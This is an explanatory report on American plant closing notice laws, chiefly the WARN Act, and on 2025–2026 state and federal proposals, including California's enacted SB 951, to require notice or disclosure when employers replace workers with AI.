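# Advance notice before AI replaces workers, on the model of plant closing laws

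## What plant closing laws require

Plant closing laws require employers to give notice a set time before ending a large number of jobs. The main American law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, requires 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. About fifteen states have their own versions, often with lower thresholds or longer notice, and most European countries adopted comparable rules earlier. The laws grew out of the decline of steel towns, but they cover offices and call centres as well as factories.

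Unions and legislators now want a similar warning when a firm uses AI to do work its staff did and so needs fewer people for it. California's legislature took up a bill of this kind, SB 951, in 2026. Some AI policy researchers also want AI companies to give notice when they automate their own research into building better AI systems. These proposals are modeled on the WARN Act.

### The federal rules

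The U.S. *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN Act) covers businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. Part-timers include anyone who has worked for the employer for fewer than six of the past twelve months, even at full hours. A business also qualifies if it has 100 employees, including part-timers, who together work 4,000 hours a week. The Act covers non-profit organisations but not ordinary government bodies.

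Two kinds of event can require notice, and both depend on how many people lose their jobs at a single site within 30 days. A plant closing is the shutdown of a site, or of an "operating unit" within it, in which at least 50 people lose their jobs. A mass layoff is a cut that does not result from a closing and that affects either 500 people or at least 50 people who make up at least 33 percent of the site's workforce. An employer with 1,500 people at one site can therefore lay off 490 of them without having to give federal notice, provided the cut does not shut down a unit, because 490 is less than 33 percent of the workforce.

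Only an "employment loss" counts towards these numbers. That means a termination, a layoff of more than six months, or a cut of more than half in someone's hours for six months. Resignations, retirements, dismissals for cause and unfilled posts do not count, so a firm can eliminate a whole department without reaching the threshold for notice if it never replaces the people who leave. The Labor Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations under the title *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), also leave out employees who move into a retraining programme that the employer runs. Contract staff count as employees of the company that has them on its payroll, so if a bank drops an outside call centre, any duty to the centre's workers falls on its operator.

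Once job cuts meet the thresholds, the employer must give written notice 60 calendar days before the first job ends. The notice goes to the workers' union or, if there is none, to each affected worker. It also goes to the state office that helps laid-off workers and to the chief elected official of the local government, typically a mayor. Part-timers do not count towards the thresholds, but they have a right to the notice. The letter to an individual worker must state whether the cut is permanent, when the job will end, whom to contact at the company, and whether senior staff have "bumping rights", which let them take a junior colleague's job if they lose their own. The employer need not explain why it is cutting the jobs.

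Employers can give less than 60 days in three situations:

- A *faltering company* may delay notice of a closing, though not of a mass layoff, if it was seeking money or business that would have kept the site open. It must have had a realistic chance of getting it, and good reason to think that a notice would scare off the lender or customer.
- *Unforeseeable business circumstances* excuse short notice where the cut follows from something sudden and outside the employer's control, such as a main client cancelling a contract without warning.
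- A *natural disaster* excuses it where the flood or earthquake is the direct cause.

An employer that relies on an exception to give short notice must prove that the exception applies, give as much notice as is practicable, and briefly explain why the notice is short. The Act also exempts strikes, most lockouts, and the end of temporary projects whose staff knew from the start that the work was temporary. A planned move to AI doesn't fit any of these provisions well, because the employer chooses the system and the date. A supplier whose largest client suddenly replaced it with an AI product would have a better claim to the exception for unforeseeable circumstances.

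An employer that fails to give notice owes each worker back pay and benefits for every day of the violation, up to 60 days or half the number of days the person had worked there, whichever is less. Any wages the employer pays for the same period reduce this debt. A firm can therefore end jobs immediately and owe the workers nothing more if it keeps paying their wages and benefits for 60 days, an arrangement called pay in lieu of notice. An employer that fails to notify the local government also faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, which it can avoid by paying the workers what it owes them within three weeks.

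Back pay is much larger than the civil penalty. A firm that dismisses, without notice, 100 people earning $1,000 a week owes them roughly $860,000 in wages, plus benefits, because 60 calendar days contain about 43 working days. The civil penalty cannot exceed $30,000.

No federal agency collects any of this money. The Labor Department writes the regulations, but under those regulations it has no legal standing in an enforcement action and gives no opinions on particular cases. Workers, unions or local governments have to sue in a federal district court. The court may make the losing side pay the winner's lawyers, and it may reduce the award if the employer acted in good faith on reasonable grounds. It may not block the closing or layoff, so workers who win get money afterward instead of the warning.

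### Where the Act came from

Before 1988, how much notice workers got depended mostly on the employer's goodwill and on whether there was a union. *Plant Closing* (1986), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's research office on technology, used a national survey of establishments with more than 100 employees. It found that blue-collar workers got seven days' notice on average and white-collar workers two weeks. The blue-collar average was two weeks in unionised establishments and two days in others. Sharon Brown's *How often do workers receive advance notice of layoffs?* (1987), based on a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of seven states, found that about two in three layoffs came without a general announcement, and that individual workers got specific notice of more than a day in only slightly more than half.

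The push for a law began with the steel mills. At a Senate hearing published as *Plant Closings, Workers' Rights, and the WARN Act's 20th Anniversary* (2009), Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio traced the WARN Act to closings in the 1970s and 1980s and the distress they left in places like Youngstown and Pittsburgh. Some states acted before Congress did. Maine passed its "Act Providing Notice or Severance Pay by Employers" in 1971, according to the Maine Legislature's record. Wisconsin followed in the mid-1970s, shortly after a company closed there and left the state without paying its workers' final wages. The fines were small, at most $500 for a firm in Maine and $50 per worker in Wisconsin. Hawaii later set its penalty at three months' wages and benefits for each worker. In *Advance Notice Provisions in Plant Closing Legislation*, the Cornell economists Ehrenberg and Jakubson (1988) counted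 more than 125 plant closing bills in 30 states between 1975 and 1983, very few of which became law.

Members of Congress had introduced plant closing bills since 1973, and the early ones would have required far more than the WARN Act does. The version a House committee approved in 1985 would have required employers to give 90 days' notice and consult worker representatives in good faith about alternatives to closing. It also directed the Labor Department to investigate complaints and seek court orders. The House removed the consultation duty, then rejected the rest by 208 votes to 203. A 1987 proposal would have required 90 days' notice from firms of 50 or more and 180 days from firms of over 500. The Heritage Foundation attacked it in *Plant Closing Laws* (1987) as a blueprint for destroying jobs. Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio and the other sponsors gave up most of this to get something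 passed, leaving a requirement of 60 days' notice from employers of 100 or more in a large trade bill.

President Reagan vetoed the trade bill on 24 May 1988, chiefly over the notice requirement. In his veto message (Reagan Library, 1988), he called voluntary notice "the humane thing to do" but objected to making it compulsory. He argued that a struggling firm forced to announce a possible closing would lose its creditors, suppliers and customers, and so would close when it might have survived. Ehrenberg and Jakubson set out the economic case for requiring notice. An employer that shuts a plant does not bear the full cost, because unemployment insurance and the surrounding town absorb part of it. A notice requirement works like a tax on closings and shifts some of that cost back to the firm, which voluntary notice does not do.

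The Senate voted 61 to 37 to override the veto on 8 June, short of the required two-thirds (Voteview, 1988). Democrats then brought back the notice requirement as a separate bill, which the Senate passed by 72 votes to 23 on 6 July (Voteview, 1988) and the House by 286 to 136. With an election three months away, Reagan let it become law without his signature on 4 August, though he insisted in a statement, also in the Reagan Library, that compulsory notice "does not create or save one job". The law took effect in February 1989.

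At the 2008 hearing Richard Trumka, then secretary-treasurer of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, named three purposes for the 60 days' notice. It gives state and local governments time to organise help, gives workers time to put their finances in order, retrain and look for work, and gives both a chance to save the jobs. The Act serves the last purpose badly, because the duty to consult had been dropped by 1988 and the Office of Technology Assessment had already found that a few months is rarely enough to rescue a failing plant. Sixty days is tight even for organising help, since the same office estimated that a full programme of counselling, job search and training takes two to four months to prepare. The Act pays for none of this, and despite the word "retraining" in its title, it neither authorises nor funds any training, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Worker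 Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* (2013).

The Office of Technology Assessment was more hopeful about workforce cuts at companies that were adopting new technology, not failing. In those cases, planning ahead could often reduce the harm to workers. Some companies had avoided forced layoffs altogether through early retirement, transfers, job sharing and leaving vacancies unfilled. Replacing workers with AI at a healthy firm belongs in this category.

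### State versions

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2025) counted fifteen states with notice laws at the end of 2025, including Ohio and Washington, which added theirs that year. Most of these states passed their laws to cover smaller employers, according to the overview *State WARN Acts*, and a few lengthened the notice period. Only Maine and New Jersey require severance, which is money an employer pays a worker because the job has ended, according to the National Law Review's *State of Employment Law* (2025). California, New York and New Jersey each depart from the federal rules in a different way.

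| Law | Employer size | Trigger | Notice | Severance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | 100 employees | Closing that ends 50 jobs; layoff of 50 people who are 33% of the site, or of 500 | 60 days | Not required |
| California | 75, counting part-timers | Layoff of 50 people in 30 days, whatever their share of the site; closing or relocation | 60 days | Not required |
| New York | 50 employees | Closing that ends 25 jobs; layoff of 25 people who are 33% of the site, or of 250 | 90 days | Not required |
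| New Jersey | 100 employees | 50 jobs ended, whatever their share of the workforce | 90 days | One week's pay per year of service |

California's remedies closely follow the federal ones, with up to 60 days' back pay, a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, and private lawsuits. The most important difference is that California has no percentage test. H.R. 5761, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would bring the federal Act closer to the state laws by covering employers with as few as 50 workers and requiring 90 days' notice.

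### An office that replaces its support staff

Suppose a company has 300 full-time employees in one California office, all of whom have worked there for more than six months. It buys an AI system to answer customer enquiries and dismisses 90 support staff within one month. They number more than 50 but are only 30 percent of the site's employees, so this is not a mass layoff under the federal Act, and no federal notice is due on that test. California's law has no percentage requirement, and 90 is over its threshold of 50, so the company must give 60 days' notice. If it dismissed 100 people, a third of the office, the federal requirement would apply as well.

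Even at 30 percent, the company may have owed federal notice if the 90 workers were its whole support department. Shutting down an operating unit can count as a plant closing, which requires notice at 50 jobs with no percentage test. Under Labor Department rules, an operating unit can be a distinct "specific work function", and it has shut down if its work has effectively ceased, even when a few employees stay on. The company could reply that the work has not ceased, because the AI system is doing it. The regulations do not address that situation. The company would have a stronger case that it owed no notice if it had 150 support staff and kept 60 of them working.

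Recent hires can also affect whether notice is due. If 40 of the 210 people who keep their jobs had joined in the past six months, they would not be counted. The 90 people dismissed would then make up nearly 35 percent of the 260 workers counted, and federal law would require notice.

New York's law would give much the same result as the federal one because it keeps the one-third test. New Jersey would require the company to give 90 days' notice and pay severance, so a support worker with six years' service would receive six weeks' pay. If the company shrank its support team over two years by not replacing people who left, none of these laws would require notice. Dismissing people in small batches could still trigger the notice requirement, because a federal rule adds together cuts made within 90 days of each other.

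The 90 support workers would have had the same rights if the company had lost a big client or moved the work abroad. Cause matters under the WARN Act mainly when an employer wants to justify short notice or show that two small layoffs were unrelated. State law has mostly worked the same way. *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, observed that existing notice law did not specifically require employers to identify cuts driven by AI or automation. The WARN Act therefore already gives workers replaced by AI 60 days' notice if the cut is large enough.

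## The case for giving workers more time before AI replaces them

Supporters of AI notice laws think that workers need more than the WARN Act's 60 days and that smaller job cuts should also require a warning. Many also want rights that the WARN Act does not give, such as paid retraining or priority for the company's other jobs. Much of the pressure comes from unions. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored SB 951, which was signed that September, and led a coalition that wrote to the legislature in support of the bill. In the letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the unions call the workers facing layoffs now "the canaries in the coal mine of AI" and describe AI as a threat to workers, government revenue and society.

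The economic case for compulsory notice predates AI. Employers know about job cuts before workers do and benefit from not telling them, and other people pay part of the cost of a layoff.

### Why employers keep quiet

If a company tells its workers early that their jobs will end, some will spend time looking for other work and some will put in less effort, so the company loses output. The workers gain, because finding a new job while still employed can spare them unemployment. The company gets no share of that gain, so it has a reason to say nothing. Workers might accept slightly lower pay in return for a warning, but they can't bargain over a layoff they don't know is coming.

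Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024) model this argument formally in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*. A worker produces output worth *y*, and a warning reduces it by a fraction *α*, so the warning costs the company *αy*. It is worth *σ* to the worker. Giving no warning is wasteful whenever *σ* is greater than *αy*, but without a law no company in the model gives one. If a warning would cost the company $2,000 and be worth $5,000 to the worker, the two are $3,000 worse off in total without it.

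A notice law gives the worker a right to the information, so the company must either warn the worker or pay enough to make up for the missing warning. With the figures above, the company will give the warning, because that costs it $2,000 and compensating the worker would cost $5,000. If the warning cost the company $5,000 and were worth only $2,000 to the worker, the company would pay the $2,000 instead. Companies therefore give notice only when it is worth more to workers than it costs them to give. The law still causes some waste in the model, because some companies put off the layoff and keep paying people whose work they no longer need.

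This argument is weaker where employment contracts already provide notice. A company can promise three months' warning in return for slightly lower pay, and some union contracts include a notice period. A law then either changes nothing or imposes a longer period than the two sides chose. *Nondisclosure as a Contract Remedy* extends the point to workers in general. Workers can't sign away their right to quit, so an employer that gives notice can't be sure its staff will stay until the end. In the paper's model, some employers and workers do better without notice, and there is no shortage of it. Compulsory notice can't increase the total value the two sides share, and it sometimes leaves both worse off.

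Few American workers had long notice before the WARN Act. Ehrenberg and Jakubson's *Why WARN* reports that in a 1988 survey of people who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years, only 7 percent said they got written notice of two months or more. That could mean contracts fail to provide notice, or that few workers wanted it at the price. Cederlöf and colleagues suggest that workers may overestimate how secure their jobs are. They also point to Sweden, where employers gave longer notice when the rules required it, although they could have paid workers to give it up.

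A notice law can also backfire, as the economist Peter Kuhn (1992) showed in *Mandatory Notice*. In his model, the outcome depends on when companies set wages. If they set wages after learning whether they will stay open, companies that expect to survive pay more to show that their jobs are safe, and workers can tell from the wage which companies plan to close. A notice law then gives workers no new information and removes the secure companies' reason to pay extra, so wages fall and profits rise. If companies set wages before they know their prospects, workers cannot tell the companies apart, and a notice law can make some people better off and nobody worse off.

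Most workers whom AI replaces today probably agreed to their pay before their employer planned to replace them, so they could not have inferred the risk from their wages. This supports a notice law. The argument may weaken as people come to expect AI to take over certain jobs, because employers who intend to keep their staff will then have a reason to show it through higher pay or job guarantees.

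### Costs the employer does not pay

Even if a worker and an employer agreed on the amount of notice that was best for them both, they would have no reason to consider the costs of a layoff to unemployment insurance and the town. The employer's payroll tax for the insurance rises after a layoff, but by less than the benefits its former workers draw. Ehrenberg and Jakubson add that a mass layoff reduces local sales and property tax revenue, and that the stress of unemployment makes more people ill and increases demand for social services. Notice reduces these costs if it helps some workers find jobs before the layoff.

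This argument does not depend on what workers know, so contracts do not answer it. But it applies equally to a company that moves its call centre abroad, so it does not by itself justify longer notice for AI. Notice is also an indirect way to charge a company for the harm it causes. *The aggregate effects of advance notice requirements (2002)*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that notice rules, unlike taxes on dismissals, do not reduce employment but can lower welfare considerably more than those taxes do. Someone who cared only about the town might therefore prefer a tax. Legislators in New York and Mississippi have proposed taxing employers that replace workers with AI, and Mississippi's bill would charge up to $10,000 per job. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* reports that neither bill gained much support.

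### Why AI might call for longer notice

Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote SB 951, argued that AI differs from earlier technology because it can "automate entire occupations almost overnight". Her statement gives no example of an occupation disappearing that fast, but some companies have made large cuts at once. According to the unions' letter, Salesforce laid off 4,000 customer support staff, and the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it was cutting about 4,000 jobs, or 40 percent of its workforce.

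An employer can give early notice only if it knows early that it will replace workers. A company that replaces a whole department usually has to choose a system, test it and connect it to its records, which should give it months to warn people. If better AI shortens that work to a few weeks, a 90-day notice period would delay the replacement, and employers would have more reason to object.

Supporters also worry that AI will affect the same occupation at many companies at once. When one factory closes, a machinist can apply to another. If most companies automate customer support within a few years, a support worker will find few similar jobs and will have to retrain. The New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026) cites, in its opening findings, research by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, on who would struggle most. Software developers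 and lawyers are highly exposed to AI, but they tend to have savings, contacts and skills they can use elsewhere. About 6.1 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are exposed and have little capacity to adapt, and about 86 percent of them are women. An extra 30 days would help a clerical worker only a little, since many training courses take much longer. This concern better supports retraining and income support than longer notice alone.

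A better reason to ask for more time is that the companies making the cuts are profitable. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said when he announced the layoffs that "our business is strong". Reagan's objection that a warning would scare off lenders and customers has little force against a growing company. Such a company can also plan months ahead and move some people into other jobs. But the same is true of profitable companies that cut jobs for other reasons, so this argument too is more about healthy employers than about AI.

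### The New Jersey and Minnesota bills

Legislators in several states introduced bills in 2025 and 2026 that would require 90 days' notice before AI replaces workers. Assemblyman William Moen sponsors New Jersey's A5316, whose Senate counterpart is S4458. Senators Maye Quade and McEwen wrote Minnesota's *S.F. No. 4576* (2026), whose House counterpart is HF 4369. The New York State Senate's *Automation displacement protection act* (2025), S8589, closely resembles the Minnesota bill.

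| | New Jersey A5316 | Minnesota SF 4576 | New York S8589 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer size | 100 employees | Equivalent of 50 full-time employees | 50 full-time employees |
| Trigger | Loss or major restructuring of 25 positions in 12 months | 10 workers, or 10% of a department if that is fewer | 25 workers, or 25% of the workforce if that is fewer |
| Who receives notice | State labor department | Workers, their union and the state | Workers, their union, the state and local officials |
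| Rights during the 90 days | None | Work or equal pay, and retraining at the employer's expense | Work or equal pay, or retraining at the employer's expense |
| Penalty | $500 to $3,000 per worker | Up to 90 days' back pay, and up to $10,000 per wilful violation | Up to 60 days' back pay, and up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations |

New Jersey's 90 days would run from the date the company puts the AI system to use, not from the date of the layoffs. The company would owe notice once it reasonably expected the system to eliminate or restructure 25 positions within a year. This is closer than the WARN Act comes to the time when an employer knows that job losses are likely and its workers don't. The bill also counts positions instead of dismissals. A company that cut 90 support jobs over two years by not replacing people who left would owe no notice under existing law, but would have to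 report the cuts under the bill's wording.

The notice would go to the state, however, not to the workers. The state would have up to 30 days to post it online, so workers who checked the website might learn of the plan only 60 days before the system started. An employer that gave no notice would be fined $3,000 per worker, paid to a state fund. That is about a third of the back pay that the federal Act would give someone earning $1,000 a week. New Jersey's existing notice and severance law would still apply to a large enough layoff. To catch employers that filed no notice, the state could compare the notices it received with unemployment claims. If 25 people had lost their jobs at a company in an industry with heavy AI job losses, the company would have 20 business days to explain why it hadn't filed.

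Most of the help in the New Jersey bill would come after the job ended. Workers could draw 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits, but only while enrolled in approved training, which the state would support with grants of up to $6,000 a year for two years. Those who took a lower-paid job could claim half the difference in pay, up to $400 a week, for a year. Someone who went from $1,000 a week to $700 would receive $150 a week.

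These payments would do little to make employers bear the cost of their decisions, because the extra unemployment benefits would not affect an employer's insurance rate. The bill would instead give the programme 15 percent of an existing state training fund. Most of that money would come from the share reserved for workers displaced for other reasons, which the bill would cut from 25 percent to 12 percent.

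Minnesota's bill is closer to what the unions want. Each affected worker would get 90 days of continued work or the equivalent pay, and the employer would also have to pay for state-approved retraining. The threshold is so low that replacing two people in a department of 20 would require notice. An employer would not owe notice or the paid period to a worker it moved to a job with similar pay and benefits. Employers that broke the rules would lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years.

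Neither bill has become law. New Jersey's went to the Assembly Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 23 June 2026, the day Moen introduced it, and FastDemocracy's *A 5316* (2026) lists no vote. The current New Jersey legislature sits until January 2028, so the bill could still advance. In Minnesota, the Senate Labor Committee approved an amended SF 4576 on 7 April and sent it to another committee, the last action listed in the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4576* (2026). A House committee discussed HF 4369 without voting on it, according to Session Daily's *Workers could be shielded from AI-related job loss*. The House ended its session in May, and a new legislature convenes on 12 January 2027, so supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

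### First claim on other jobs and a ban on dismissal

Earlier versions of SB 951 would have given workers two further protections. One was a right of first bid, which would have required employers with more than 100 workers to give people who lost their jobs to AI the first chance at the company's other open positions. If a company replaced 90 support staff while hiring 15 people in sales, the support staff could apply for those jobs before the company looked elsewhere. The right is a small burden on an employer with suitable vacancies, but it doesn't help workers when there are none. Local governments objected that it would conflict with civil service rules, under which they already fill vacancies by examination, seniority and lists of former employees. In the June 2026 version, union contracts overrode the right where the two conflicted, but that would not have resolved a conflict with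 civil service rules.

The other protection was a ban on dismissing workers during the notice period without "reasonable and substantiated cause". Most American employers can dismiss people at any time without giving a reason. Under the ban, an employer that had given notice would have needed a documented reason, such as misconduct, to end the job early. The ban would apparently also have stopped employers from paying workers instead of giving them notice, because they could not have ended the job on the day they announced the cut.

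Minnesota's bill also bans early dismissal, except for just cause, but it lets the employer send people home on equal pay. The model by Cederlöf and colleagues supports this approach. In it, notice laws work well because a company can pay workers instead of warning them when a warning would be too costly, for example where staff handle sensitive customer accounts. A strict ban on early dismissal would remove that choice. California's legislators left both protections out of the July 2026 text of SB 951.

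## The case for labelling and counting AI layoffs

A more modest proposal would keep existing notice periods and make employers state when AI is behind a job cut. Its supporters think governments know too little about AI layoffs to choose well among longer notice, paid retraining and other remedies, so they want to collect the facts first. California took this approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version of SB 951 without the bill's original 90-day notice period. Connecticut has a similar law, and New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make employers report every year.

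### What governments don't know

The California Assembly committee that reviewed SB 951 found that policymakers had no reliable data on when, where and how AI was contributing to layoffs, hiring freezes and the loss of whole occupations. Employers did not have to report AI's role in the layoff notices they already sent to the state.

The best-known American count comes from a private company, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies the reasons employers give when they announce cuts. According to its latest figures, reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These figures depend on what employers choose to announce, and a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave may announce nothing.

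The right remedy depends on how companies are replacing people. If they do it mostly through large layoffs, longer notice would reach many of the workers affected. If they mostly stop hiring, the people who lose out are job seekers, who get no layoff notice and need training or help finding other work. A legislature that doesn't know which is happening could pass the wrong law. Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring* reproduces a memo in which State Senator Michelle Hinchey made a similar argument for New York's bill. Hinchey noted that some research attributed almost 55,000 layoffs in 2025 to AI while other researchers expected AI to create jobs, and quoted the RAND Corporation's conclusion that "more data collection is necessary".

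Disclosure also costs employers much less than longer notice. Suppose a company replaces 90 people who each earn $1,000 a week and has no more work for them. Extending the notice period from 60 to 90 days would cost it roughly $390,000 in wages, while adding a label to a notice it already has to send costs little more than the time to write it. The low cost makes it easier to win votes from both parties. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner sponsor a reporting bill in the Senate. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who co-leads the House version, said that AI will transform the workforce "but we don't yet know when, how or to what extent".

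Some employers object even to reporting. The Business Council of New York State's memo *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes the state's bill and calls the annual report "intensive".

For unions, the main drawback of collecting data first is delay. If AI can automate occupations almost overnight, as Senator Gómez Reyes argued, a state that spends two years gathering data may not learn what it should have done until many of the jobs are gone. Gómez Reyes called the law Newsom signed an "important first step", but the version introduced in the spring would have collected data and protected workers at the same time.

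### How SB 951 changed

The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) considered an early version in April. It would have created a separate California Worker Technological Displacement Act and required employers to give 90 days' notice before replacing 25 workers or 25 percent of their workforce, whichever was fewer. This version also included the right of first bid and the ban on dismissal during the notice period.

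This version would also have required an employer that permanently ended hiring for an occupation because of AI to send the state a "technology hiring disruption notice", even if it laid nobody off. The state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces wage and hour laws, could have inspected company records and issued citations. Workers, their representatives and local governments could have sued (Ogletree, 2026), and courts could have ordered employers who lost to pay the other side's legal fees.

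Legislators then narrowed the bill in stages, according to the official digests of each version. They first cut the notice period to 60 days and removed the percentage test. An 80-person company replacing 20 workers would have owed notice under the first version, because 20 is a quarter of 80, but not under the second. By 22 June the threshold had risen from 25 workers to 50 in any 30-day period, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). The separate Act would by then have had the same threshold and notice period as California's existing notice requirement.

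The June version also applied only to layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automation. A company could have avoided it by showing that it would have cut some of the jobs anyway, for example because sales had fallen. Few layoffs have a single cause, so this wording might have exempted most of the cuts the bill was meant to reveal.

In July, legislators dropped the separate Act and amended the state's existing notice law, the Cal/WARN Act. They removed the right of first bid and the ban on dismissal. In return, the bill covered more layoffs, because AI now had to be the cause "in whole or in substantial part". They kept the hiring notice, with a penalty of up to $500 a day for employers that failed to send one. By the final votes on 31 August, they had removed the hiring notice too, and the bill instead required a state agency to study the subject.

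| Version of SB 951 | Notice of AI layoffs | When a company stops hiring because of AI | First bid and ban on dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 90 days, for 25 workers or 25% of the workforce | Notice to the state and local bodies | Both |
| June 2026 | 60 days, for 50 workers in 30 days | Notice to the state | Both |
| July 2026 | Existing 60-day notice, with a label and details | Notice to the state | Neither |
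| Enacted, September 2026 | Existing 60-day notice, with a label and details | State study due by 2028 | Neither |

The Assembly passed the final text by 56 votes to 15, and the Senate by 29 to 10. Newsom signed it on 30 September along with other laws on AI at work, including a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone (ABC News, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

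### What California employers must disclose

The law firm Littler, in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), notes that the law leaves Cal/WARN's thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties as they were. What changes is the content of the notice. Under SB 951 as enacted, an employer whose layoff, closing or relocation results wholly or substantially from AI or other automation must add:

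- the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top;
- the number, occupation and work location of the jobs lost mainly to automation;
- the job functions that AI or other technology will take over;
- the type of AI system or other technology involved.

In the earlier example, a company replaces 90 of the 300 people in its California office with an AI system that answers customers. It already owed those 90 workers 60 days' notice. It must now also state in the notice that it is cutting 90 customer support jobs because of AI, and list the tasks the system will do, such as answering billing questions and processing refunds. It must describe the system, for example as a customer service chatbot, but need not name the product or its supplier.

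The notice still goes to the workers, the local workforce board, the city and county, and the Employment Development Department, the state agency that runs unemployment insurance. The label could help workers decide what to do next. A support worker whose company is moving its office can look for the same job elsewhere, but one who learns that a chatbot will handle refunds and billing questions has a reason to ask whether other employers are about to do the same, and whether to train for different work. The department must publish a summary of the labelled notices and, every quarter, a statewide summary of the job losses they report.

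The enacted text sets no starting date. California laws of this kind normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so employers' new duties should begin on 1 January 2027. Giella gives July 2027, but nothing in the text supports that date. Employers must give notice 60 days before the jobs end, so the labels will mostly appear on notices of layoffs that take effect in March 2027 or later.

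SB 951 adds no penalty for leaving out the label. Courts would have to decide whether a notice sent on time but without the AI details counts as a failure to give notice, which Cal/WARN already penalises. An employer has to judge for itself whether AI was a "substantial" cause, a term the law does not define.

The bigger limitation is that labels appear only on notices that employers already have to send. If a company replaces 40 people, or doesn't refill 90 support jobs as people leave over two years, it stays below Cal/WARN's threshold and the state's quarterly summaries will omit the cuts. The summaries therefore can't show whether the threshold is too high, which is one of the main things a legislator considering a stronger law would want to know.

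The study of hiring is meant to fill part of this gap. By 1 January 2028 the Employment Development Department must report to the legislature on how AI affects hiring in different industries, occupations and regions. The law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation or position, at least partly because of AI or other automation. It counts even if current staff stay and the company's total number of jobs does not fall. Employers do not have to report these cessations. The department may recommend a notice requirement for them, including when employers should send the notice and what it should contain. But the report need only cover one of four topics, and a summary of existing research would satisfy the law. The provision expires at the start of 2029.

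### Connecticut, New York and Congress

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in June 2026, is the closest to California's law. According to Giella, it requires employers issuing WARN notices to say whether the job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. It took effect in October, before California's. At the federal level, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would also use the WARN Act, by amending it. Unless legislators also lower the thresholds for notice, these disclosures can cover only layoffs large enough to require one.

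New York's S8706-B, also called the AI Labor Information Act, does not depend on layoff notices. Both houses passed it in June 2026, as the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports. The bill text published by the New York State Senate (2026) covers any business that operates in the state and either has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded. Each would report to the state Department of Labor by 1 March on the previous calendar year. It would have to estimate:

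- how many employees lost their jobs or some of their hours because of AI;
- how many people it hired, or gave more hours, because of AI;
- how many previously filled positions it decided not to fill because of AI.

AI need only be part of the reason in each case, a lower bar than California's "substantial part". The business would also have to describe what it uses AI for, how often, who oversees it and how it protects sensitive personal data. The department would publish totals by industry, region and business size within 120 days of the deadline.

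An employer that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $500 a day, but the state would have to waive or reduce it if the employer corrected the violation within 90 days of being told of it. A company could therefore wait for a warning and file late at little or no cost.

Legislators strengthened New York's bill as it moved forward, the opposite of what happened in California. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) includes the earlier versions. The first covered only businesses resident in New York with more than 100 employees, or publicly traded ones. The final text covers companies based elsewhere that do business in the state, and halves the threshold to 50 employees. It doesn't require those employees to work in New York, so a firm with 60 staff in Ohio and a handful in New York would apparently have to report.

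Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill, and had not taken a public position on it when the National Law Review (2026) article appeared. In August, Hinchey and union leaders publicly urged her to sign (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Hochul has both signed and vetoed AI bills. In November she vetoed one that would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their answers might be wrong (Clark, *Full list*, 2026). If she signs the reporting bill, the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027, which leaves the department about two months to write the forms. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) suggests that Hochul might agree to sign in return for a later first deadline.

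The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would apply a similar idea nationally. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the US Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Jacobs said the data would also cover hiring and retraining. Warner and Hawley introduced the Senate bill in 2025, and two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026.

| Scheme | Who reports | What | When | To whom |
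|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 (law) | Employers giving a Cal/WARN notice | AI layoffs, tasks automated, type of AI | 60 days before the jobs end | Workers, state and local bodies |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 (law) | Employers giving a WARN notice | Whether AI or other technology is connected to the cut | With the notice | The state |
| New York S8706-B (passed by both houses) | Businesses with more than 50 employees, or publicly traded | Jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI; how the business uses AI | Every year | State labor department |
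| Warner–Hawley bill (introduced) | Companies and federal agencies | AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining | Every quarter | US labor department |

### Warning before a cut and counting after it

A report, unlike a notice, comes after the jobs have ended. Suppose a company with offices in California and New York replaces 90 support staff in each state on 1 June 2027. The California workers must receive a labelled notice by 2 April, and their jobs should appear in one of the state's quarterly summaries in 2027. In New York, the company's report to the state would not be due until 1 March 2028, and the department would have until 29 June 2028 to publish its totals, almost 13 months after the workers lost their jobs. If the cut was large enough, the New York workers would still get 90 days' warning, but under the state's existing notice law rather than through the new report.

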